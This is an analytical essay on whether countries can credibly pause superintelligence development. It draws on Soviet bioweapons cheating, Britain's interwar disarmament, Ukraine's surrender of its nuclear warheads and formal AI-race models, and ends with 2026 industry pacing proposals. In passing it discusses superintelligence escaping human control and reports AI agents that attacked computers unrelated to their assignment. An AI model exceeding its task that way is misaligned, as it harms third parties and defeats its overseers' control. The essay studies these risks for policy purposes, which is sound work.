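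The secret biological programme and Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing together suggest that the Soviet Union kept promises more readily when other countries could check whether it had. They could not check biological work, because the same laboratory could make vaccines or weapons. AI poses a similar problem. A large commercial industry could hide a forbidden project, as Soviet drug factories did, unless governments find a reliable way to verify what its data centres are doing. But China is a different autocracy, so the Soviet record is only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do.

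### Surviving a long deception

The United States could withstand Soviet cheating because it had a nuclear deterrent, and because biological weapons were too unpredictable to win a war against a nuclear power. A state that abstained from superintelligence might have neither protection, so the length of a rival's deception would matter far more.

Suppose a secret programme has a fixed chance of producing a decisive strategic advantage in each year it goes undetected. Over 18 years, a 1% annual chance comes to about 17%, and a 10% annual chance to about 85%. For biological weapons the annual chance was probably close to zero, so the long delay in detection did little damage. In an intelligence explosion, a breach might have to be detected within months.

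The cheating also endangered the Soviet Union itself. The people who died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. When the Soviet state collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their work, and the programme's materials remained in poorly funded laboratories. American and European governments paid to convert many of these sites, and Leitenberg concluded that virtually nothing had spread to other countries.

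None of this persuaded Soviet leaders to stop. As early as 1937, a researcher developing a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself and travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He and two people he infected there died. Zilinskas records that the Kremlin decided the institute was a danger to the capital and moved it to an island about 350 kilometres away, where the work continued.

That response counts against the hope that an autocracy would give up superintelligence for fear of an accident. But the Soviet leaders could protect themselves by moving the danger somewhere else. Distance would give little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so rulers who took that possibility seriously would have a stronger reason to hold back than Stalin did.

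## British disarmament after 1919 and Ukraine's surrender of nuclear warheads

Soviet cheating on biological weapons did the United States no known harm. People who argue that restraint invites aggression usually cite two cases that ended much worse. Britain cut its armed forces after the First World War and was poorly prepared for the Second. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil and Russia promised to respect its borders, but Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022.

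### The Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would not fight "any great war during the next ten years". The prime minister, David Lloyd George, needed to cut spending and thought only armaments offered large savings, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The policy, later called the Ten Year Rule, set no conditions for other countries, so it was unilateral restraint, though it was based on a forecast of peace rather than a taboo.

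The original forecast was correct, since the next great war began 20 years later. The problem began in July 1928, when Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the government to roll the rule forward. The services now had to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", as *British War Production* (Postan, 1952) words it. A fixed forecast would have expired unless someone renewed it, but the rolling one continued until someone cancelled it. From September 1929 onwards it was wrong, because war was less than ten years away.

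The Chiefs of Staff, who led the three services, expressed more concern about the rule in each annual report from 1928. In February 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, they denounced it. *Between the Wars*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's war economy, records their complaints that no other country had such a policy and that it had caused the arms industry to decay. The Cabinet cancelled the rule in March, ten months before Hitler took power.

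### Spending and the state of the forces

Britain spent £146 million on its forces in 1922–23 and £131 million the year after, according to the service figures in Hansard (1925), the record of Parliament. Net spending then stayed fairly level, averaging £112 million a year from 1922 to 1934 (Hansard, *Defence expenditure*). Only a small part of this bought weapons, about £23 million a year between 1924 and 1933 according to Postan.

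His next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, gives estimates for the following years in millions of pounds. The totals from 1937 include state arms factories.

| Year ending March | Army | Navy | Air force | Total equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 37.2 |
| 1935 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 42.6 |
| 1936 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 60.7 |
| 1937 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 104.2 |
| 1938 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 182.2 |
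| 1939 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 273.1 |

Britain's total defence spending rose from £137 million in 1935–36 to £400 million in 1938–39. But Germany still spent far more on armaments in 1938, the equivalent of £1,710 million, or nearly a quarter of its national income, while Britain spent £358 million, or about 7%.

The army suffered most. In 1935 a government committee recommended a field force of 17 divisions, but in 1938, the year of the Munich crisis, Britain had only two ready to fight on the Continent. The navy had planned to base eight capital ships at Singapore against Japan, but by the summer of 1939 it could spare only two. Although the air force had first claim on money by 1938, its front line was much weaker than Germany's when war came. It had, however, built up deeper reserves in some areas.

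### Why recovery took so long

War came seven and a half years after the Cabinet cancelled the rule, but the government was slow to use that time to rearm. It did not set up a committee to examine the gaps in Britain's defences until November 1933. When the committee asked for £82 million over five years, the Cabinet cut the programme by a third. Until July 1935 ministers were trying to complete plans from the 1920s, which Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, judges to have been out of date from the start. In early 1936 they approved the first programmes designed for the dangers of the 1930s.

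Even then the government would not let rearmament disturb ordinary trade. Firms busy with civilian orders made the armed services wait, and in September 1937 the air minister warned that the policy would delay the aircraft programme by two years. Scheme F, then the main programme, was meant to supply 8,000 aircraft in three years. After two years the air force had received 4,500, but about 3,000 of these came from older orders and were not of the latest types. The Cabinet stopped protecting normal trade on 22 March 1938, just after Germany occupied Austria. It did not plan for a large land war in Europe until the spring of 1939.

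York assumed in his hydrogen bomb scenarios that the United States would respond at once, but Britain's record shows that a democracy can take years to respond to a much more visible threat. Truman, however, took only four months to respond to the first Soviet atomic test. Britain was slow partly because the warnings from German rearmament came gradually, and none settled the argument at home until the late 1930s.

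### How much was the rule to blame?

In the 1980s John Ferris showed that the Ten-Year Rule had little effect before 1924 and that the Treasury had much less power over the services in the early years. Historians had previously thought that the Treasury used the rule to control defence spending from 1919 to 1932. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* (Ferris 1989) places the Treasury's victory in those two years. The early budgets fit his account. In 1919 the government set a defence target of £135 million for a normal year, but the estimate for 1921–22 was £193.4 million (Crafts 2012).

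It is less disputed that the rule helped the Treasury hold spending down from 1925 to 1932, though other pressures also kept spending low. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, a mutual agreement, limited the fleet until 1936. The Depression squeezed every budget, and navy estimates fell to £50.2 million in 1932, their lowest point of the decade, according to The Naval Review's *Depression and Recession*. Gibbs blames the gaps of 1933 on the rule, on the optimism about foreign affairs that made it acceptable, and on a shortage of money.

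Some historians also dispute that the rule ruined the arms industry. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a London School of Economics thesis, traces the neglect of specialist arms makers largely to the First World War. Ordinary firms had mass-produced weapons during the war, so officials saw the specialists as less important to future supply.

After 1932 the main dispute was over money. Chancellors argued that Britain could win only a long war, which would require sound finances, and that spending too much on arms in peacetime might therefore weaken it. Price (1998) argues in *A Different Kind of Nation* that Britain's financial unpreparedness had political origins in doctrines that the government formed in the 1920s and kept after it left the gold standard in 1931. Britain still had more than a million unemployed men when war broke out, which suggests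 that it could have produced more weapons without giving up as much civilian output as ministers feared.

A rough calculation also suggests that the later delays mattered more than the rule. Britain spent about £23 million a year on armaments in the ten years to 1933. Doubling that would have added about £230 million over the decade, less than Britain spent on equipment in 1938–39 alone. Much of the extra equipment would have been obsolete by 1939. Even in 1934 and 1935 the air force did not want many of the available aircraft, because much better designs such as the Spitfire were on the way. Steady orders might have done more good by preserving factories and skilled workers, which take longer to replace than aircraft.

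The rule therefore left Britain with a low starting point, but much of the slow recovery was due to decisions made after the rule ended. This helps the case for a pause on AI only a little, because a government that ended a pause might face similar resistance from finance ministries, businesses and voters who had grown used to the pause.

### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, almost 4,000 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Ukraine had sent the tactical ones to Russia by May 1992. According to Mearsheimer's *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), 1,656 strategic weapons remained: 1,240 warheads on 176 intercontinental missiles and 416 bombs for long-range aircraft. If Ukraine had kept them under its own control, it would have had the third-largest nuclear force in the world.

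But Ukraine did not have that control, although it guarded and maintained the weapons with help from Russian experts. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose grouping of former Soviet republics, formally decided on any launch, and the launch codes were in Moscow. Ukraine had the right to veto a launch but no way to enforce it. John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, thought that Ukraine might already have ultimate control of the bombers and that it was developing a command system that could launch the missiles without Moscow's permission.

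Ukraine had said before independence that it would give up nuclear weapons. Blair (1993) recounts in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that the country's doubts began with the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. The plotters sent the commander of the Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to warn Ukrainian leaders that the army would move in unless they obeyed.

### Mearsheimer's case and the cost of keeping the weapons

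Mearsheimer thought Russia and Ukraine were likely to quarrel, and he named Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet among the possible causes. Russia was about three times as powerful by population and output, so he expected a Ukrainian army to fight hard but eventually lose. He did not think any Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, so he saw nuclear weapons as its only remaining deterrent. Russia could not rule out that Ukraine would use them if it faced defeat, and he believed this doubt would be enough to prevent an invasion.

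*The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1993, opposed Mearsheimer but granted that his arguments were not trivial. Sinovets and Budjeryn, working from archives and interviews in both countries, question whether Ukrainian leaders saw the weapons as he did. Ukraine developed a claim to own the weapons as one of the Soviet Union's heirs, whereas American officials assumed that its leaders wanted a deterrent against Russia. A state can claim to own weapons without planning to use them, and can ask for payment in return for giving them up.

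Mariana Budjeryn's later history, *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), stresses that Ukraine was far from having a usable deterrent and that building one would have cost a lot. Ukrainian factories had made some of the missiles, but the country could not enrich uranium or manufacture warheads. Warheads need regular servicing and eventual replacement, so a deterrent that still worked in 2014 would have required a new nuclear weapons industry. Ukraine would have had to pay for this during an economic collapse, and the United States and Russia would both have opposed it. It could also have become an outcast when, as a new state, it needed recognition, loans and trade.

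The most dangerous time would have been before Ukraine gained full control of the arsenal. Mearsheimer accepted that Russia would consider a preventive war to destroy it, but he thought the risk of even ragged nuclear retaliation would deter Russia. His case depends heavily on that judgement. Suppose that disarming left Ukraine with a 30% chance of a later invasion, and that a finished deterrent would have reduced this to 5%. Keeping the weapons would have lowered the total risk of attack to 14.5% if the chance of a preventive attack was 10%, but raised it to 33.5% if that chance was 30%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the later invasions don't show what would have happened if Ukraine had kept the weapons.

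### The Budapest Memorandum

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for Ukraine's power reactors. The United States also helped pay to dismantle the missiles and silos. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum the same day. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it (Respublica, *The nuclear message from Russia to the rest of the world*). The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

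The Budapest Memorandum offered Ukraine only assurances, though popular accounts often call it a guarantee, as ThinkScotland's *Is Prof. Mearsheimer being proven right about nuclear deterrence?* (2023) does. The signatories promised not to attack Ukraine, but they did not promise to defend it if someone else did. They agreed to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

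Russia broke its promises in 2014, when it annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and it launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Mearsheimer was right that Crimea could cause a conflict and that Ukraine would have no Western guarantee, but he wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep the weapons whatever other states did. He also gave Ukraine's army little chance of stopping a Russian attack, but it drove Russian forces back from Kyiv in 2022.

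### How these cases differ from abstaining

Neither Britain nor Ukraine abstained from a new technology. Britain reduced forces it already knew how to build, mainly to save money, and it kept designing better aircraft. Its restraint did harm because reversing it took so long. But the Channel, the navy and the air force's fighters gave Britain time to finish rearming even after France fell. If a rival's AI capabilities grew over months, a democracy that took as long to restart its own programme as Britain took to rearm might never recover.

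Ukraine traded away nuclear weapons that it could not yet use, while Russia kept its own. Ukraine could not get its weapons back, but Russia could break its promise at any time. Ukraine also had no other deterrent and no ally bound to fight for it. A United States that abstained from superintelligence would come to resemble Ukraine only if a rival's system could neutralise the American nuclear arsenal. Democracies without nuclear weapons already rely on other countries' guarantees, so their safety would depend partly on whether those countries could still honour them.

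A broken exchange can also discourage other countries from disarming. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded from Ukraine's experience that "the expected rate of return from denuclearization has fallen". Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, discussed his claim alongside Mearsheimer's article. A government asked to give up part of its AI programme in return for promises would have reason to demand more than Ukraine received.

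## Two formal models of a Chinese–American race

None of the historical cases involved a danger comparable to losing control of superintelligence, but formal models of an AI race can include that danger. The models can show which assumptions make racing or holding back the rational choice for a state, though not how dangerous superintelligence is.

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose two teams have capabilities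 between 0 and 1, neither knows its own or the other's, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With five such teams it is 80%, and with two teams that are half as hostile to each other it is zero. Surprisingly, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities.

### RAND's model: baseline or accelerated development

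*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies game theory to two countries, such as the United States and China, developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between baseline and accelerated development, the latter of which puts less effort into reducing risk.

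The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B* by adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which accounts for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

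Before subtracting the cost *c*, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) by accelerating while its rival does not. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is smaller. In the invented example below, A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 25%, so the gain is 2.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
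|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 8 − *c* | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 6 − *c* | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 4 − *c* | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma when *c* is 3. A country needs less confidence in its rival when the danger is greater. In this example, baseline is the better choice when the chance that the rival also chooses it exceeds 2/*c*, which is 67% when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 10.

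Against a rival that is sure to accelerate, baseline development is worse than accelerating by 2, however large *c* is, because the model treats one accelerating country as being as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues recognise that this assumption matters. In the example, if a second accelerating country raised *c* by more than 2, baseline development would be the better choice even against a rival that accelerated.

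They also studied a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country collects a return from ordinary progress in AI, and these returns can sustain cooperation even when the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *c* is 1, and that in each round without AGI a country earns 1 if both choose baseline, 0.8 if both accelerate and 2 if it accelerates alone. Each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Keeping to baseline is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 31%. Above that, the threat is too weak, because the game will probably end before the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. A government that believes AGI is imminent therefore faces nearly the same choice as in the one-round game.

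The model has a more basic limit as evidence about a taboo. The RAND team assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, which rules out a world in which nobody builds it. They use "cooperation" to mean that both countries build AGI at a careful speed. Careful development also carries none of the cost *c*. Even if a country could choose not to build AGI, it would have little reason to do so, because a lone careful developer would collect A without causing any danger. Supporters of a ban reject the assumption that careful development is safe. The model is better suited to studying whether two countries would agree to slow down.

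### Roussel's model: four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium directly. Their May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their model has two unequal states, a frontrunner and a laggard.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between frontrunner and laggard | 0 for parity, with no upper limit |
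| W | Winner's advantage | 0 if the loser does as well as the winner, 1 if the loser gets nothing |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | Measured against a safe win, which is worth 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | Above 0 |
| *s* | Safety | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

A state's expected utility depends on its own safety level, *s*, and its rival's, *t*:

EU = P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*t*(1 − W) − (1 − *t*)C]

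If the state wins, it gets 1 with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a catastrophe. If the rival wins, the probability of catastrophe depends on the rival's safety level, and the state gets 1 − W if there isn't one. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, whichever one causes it.

When both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while its rival pauses, the gap Δ shifts by 0.15 in the racing state's favor. Safety slows a state down, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but in this model a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

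The model gives each state two thresholds for C. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, and let *b* be (1 − *s*)/σ, using the safety level of a racing state. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × L − 1

If its rival races, the state should pause only when

C ≥ [*s*W/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*b*) − 1) × L − 1

The value of C determines which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, which is a trust dilemma, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

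### A small lead and a large one

The paper shows the thresholds as curves. The numbers from here on are not the paper's own but were calculated by putting chosen values into its formulas. W is 1, which means the loser gets nothing, while *s* is 0.85 and σ is 0.1. Each state should pause if C is above the value shown.

| Gap (Δ) | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
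|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 3.93 | 17.8 |

With a gap of 0.1, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. The outcome then depends on how bad losing control would be.

| C | Frontrunner's best policy | Laggard's best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause only if the laggard does | Race whatever the frontrunner does | Both race (Preemption) |
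| 3.5 | Pause only if the laggard does | Pause only if the frontrunner does | Both pause or both race (Trust) |
| 6 | Pause whatever the laggard does | Pause only if the frontrunner does | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

At C = 1, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did too, but the laggard would race while the frontrunner paused, so both race. The laggard is harder to persuade because it would have only a 27% chance of winning if both paused, so it gives up less by taking risks. For the same reason, a mutual pause can be harder to reach when one state has a small lead than when the two are level. At parity, both states would accept a mutual pause once C passed 1.59, but with a gap of 0.1 the laggard would accept one only once C passed 2.79.

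A large lead changes the frontrunner's choice. With a gap of 0.3 and C equal to 2, the frontrunner would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses and the laggard races, it still wins about 82% of the time. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% in a mutual race to about 2.7%, because catastrophe now occurs only if the laggard wins and then loses control. Pausing is worth 0.76 to the frontrunner and racing 0.51, so it pauses. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

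This is Subversion, and it contradicts the realist premise that pausing while a rival races is the worst outcome. The frontrunner's restraint helps the laggard, but the frontrunner is still better off than in a mutual race. Nobody can say whether the real American lead corresponds to a gap of 0.1 or 0.3, because the gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic output into one unitless number, and a lead measured in months can't be converted directly into it.

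Two other changes make restraint easier. With a gap of 0.1, if the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value of winning, the laggard would join a mutual pause once C exceeded 1.65 instead of 2.79. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, that threshold falls to 1.19. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, the two states' chances of winning always add to 100%, so one of them is certain to build it. A higher σ instead means that luck matters more, and that a lead or the speed gained by cutting corners matters less.

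### A pause that can still win

In the last example, the frontrunner pauses and then wins 82% of the time, which would be impossible if it had stopped building. Roussel's team describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in their model a pausing state continues towards superintelligence more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. The result therefore supports a frontrunner using part of its lead to improve safety. That is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to a taboo, though with these numbers the frontrunner slows down permanently, not just at a critical moment.

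The result is very different if the model assumes that a pausing state cannot win. If one state stops and the other races, the racer wins for certain and has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A mutual race carries the same risk, so a state never benefits from stopping alone, as in the RAND model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for races to be first. When a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they move. A nation then prefers even a slim chance of controlling the system to being the follower, which the paper assumes has no chance. In Roussel's version the harm does not cancel, because a state that slows down may still win safely. The two papers differ in what they assume a slower state can still achieve, more than in how bad they assume a catastrophe would be.

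The cancellation does not rule out a mutual halt, because there is no catastrophe to share if neither state builds. Suppose that both states value the present at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so once C exceeds about 2.3, each state prefers to stop if the other stops. The altered model has no Safe Harmony or Subversion. The states face a trust dilemma if C is high enough, and otherwise both race. True abstention could then be rational for a state if its rival also abstained, but unilateral abstention could be rational only if two racers were more dangerous than one.

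The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and his co-authors base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such surveys measure concern about advanced AI in general. They do not show how much danger a government would add by racing, or that a slower project would have no risk. In the original model, with a gap of 0.1, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the choice of risk has a large effect.

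| Risk if a racing state wins | Laggard joins a pause if C exceeds | Frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.31 |
| 15% | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 10.98 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to accept but makes it harder to pause alone, because the model uses one number for both danger and speed. A state that accepts a 30% risk instead of 15% also gets twice the boost over a pausing rival. If most safety work turned out to take little time, the two effects would no longer occur together.

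Both states also have the same C in the model, and the countries in the RAND model share one assessment of the danger, but real governments may disagree about it. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the United States, the frontrunner, puts C at 6 while China puts it at 1. The United States then pauses and China races, whatever the other does, and America's chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%. The United States has still chosen correctly by its own estimate of the danger, but a realist would say that China had exploited its fear.

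Roussel's team argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern but do not give a value for C, and most of the evidence comes from before 2025. Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September 2026 suggests that a government's estimate can also fall. China's estimate matters more than America's if China is the laggard, but little of their evidence concerns it.

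### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma. They accept the realist's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons. First, a rival might attack the project. Second, superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Third, a system able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home and make a coup far easier, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

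If they are right, modellers should not follow Roussel's team in varying the winner's advantage, W, and the risk of catastrophe independently, because a large W would usually come with a high risk. The threat to democracy would also make winning less valuable. Abraham's team mention linking rewards to risks as a possible extension of their model.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their argument requires the reverse.) With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

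That conclusion depends on holding back alone being only one point worse than a mutual race. A realist who expects a rival's victory to end the country's independence would put the difference higher. If holding back alone were worth −20, the state would need to be 72% confident that its rival would hold back too.

They also give an example in which a state would race. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. If it refrains, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, and it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would accept its own 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk from China. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, that government would refrain.

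*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, includes an option missing from the two main models, in which neither side builds superintelligence and the payoff is zero. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss −1, and a catastrophe −D. If the winner loses control with probability *r*, racing against a rival that holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − *r*) − *r*D, so mutual restraint is better when *r* exceeds 1/(1 + D).

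The commentator Hunter Ash claimed that the deterrence argument for a treaty fails unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%". That is about right if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, which makes D equal to 1 and the threshold 50%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a comparable figure for a game in which a player hit by a disaster loses only its own winnings. When players must choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, mutual safety becomes stable only once the maximum risk reaches about 52%, and mutual unsafe development remains stable until about 92%.

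A treaty becomes possible at the essay's threshold, but at that point each side still has to be certain that the other will comply. In general, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds (1 − *r*)/(*r*D). With D at 9, a risk of 15% requires 63% confidence and a risk of 20% requires 44%. Against a rival that is sure to race, racing remains the better choice at any risk below 100%. The essay also quotes Aschenbrenner's objection that fear of breakout would make any agreement unstable, and it accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

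*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does present the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, much like Grieco's formula. Pausing always lowers a state's security under this definition, because the danger of losing control is left out. If the multiple is below 1, two states that race equally fast are even more secure by this measure than two that pause. The paper counts the danger only when it compares the result with what would be best for the world. The earlier objection to states that care only about the gap applies here too.

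*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic than the one by Abraham and colleagues. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each chooses to sabotage the other. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. So does repeated play, which can make cooperation possible in the earlier model. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

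### Slowing down step by step

Roussel's team suggest adding a third choice between pausing and racing, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety. This resembles pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of the most capable AI systems without stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models pacing between two firms. In the model, the level of capability that is safe rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. A firm that exceeds this level risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

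When the firms are level, they pause to let safety catch up if their systems are only a little above the threshold, but they race if they are far above it. Restraint is therefore easier to establish early. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing, but none of these guarantees it. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can. States may behave differently from firms, since a firm that falls behind loses profits while a state may fear for its independence.

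Pacing also requires each side to see roughly what the other is doing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes a disaster more likely, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Rivals who move step by step can also use it to notice a breach and respond.

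An inspection system might therefore work best if it showed whether a state was keeping to an agreed limit but not how close it was to a breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman describe a related problem in ordinary arms control, where inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. They expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because training it would require very large data centres that other countries could observe from outside. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread the training across many sites or use far less computing power.

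## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the objection that China would gain

The choice in Roussel's model became a public dispute in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down work on the most capable systems. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but safety work would have time to keep up.

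Two developments had persuaded Amodei, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, which could make progress accelerate. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had also attacked computers unrelated to their assignment, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents with similar faults could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

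### An extra year or two

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that they might need waivers from the American government, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

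Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. The other two steps require cooperation from others.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. But in a later passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and the Americans reach the critical level a year later than planned, Chinese companies that kept to their old pace would reach it three months before the Americans.

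The plan therefore depends on Chinese progress slowing too, by agreement or under pressure, and Amodei wanted both. He backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a lagging developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they would also slow down when those models improved more slowly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that pacing would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

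The New Indian Express objects that Amodei was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It places his plan in Subversion, the world in Roussel's model where the frontrunner slows down and the laggard races. It adds that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

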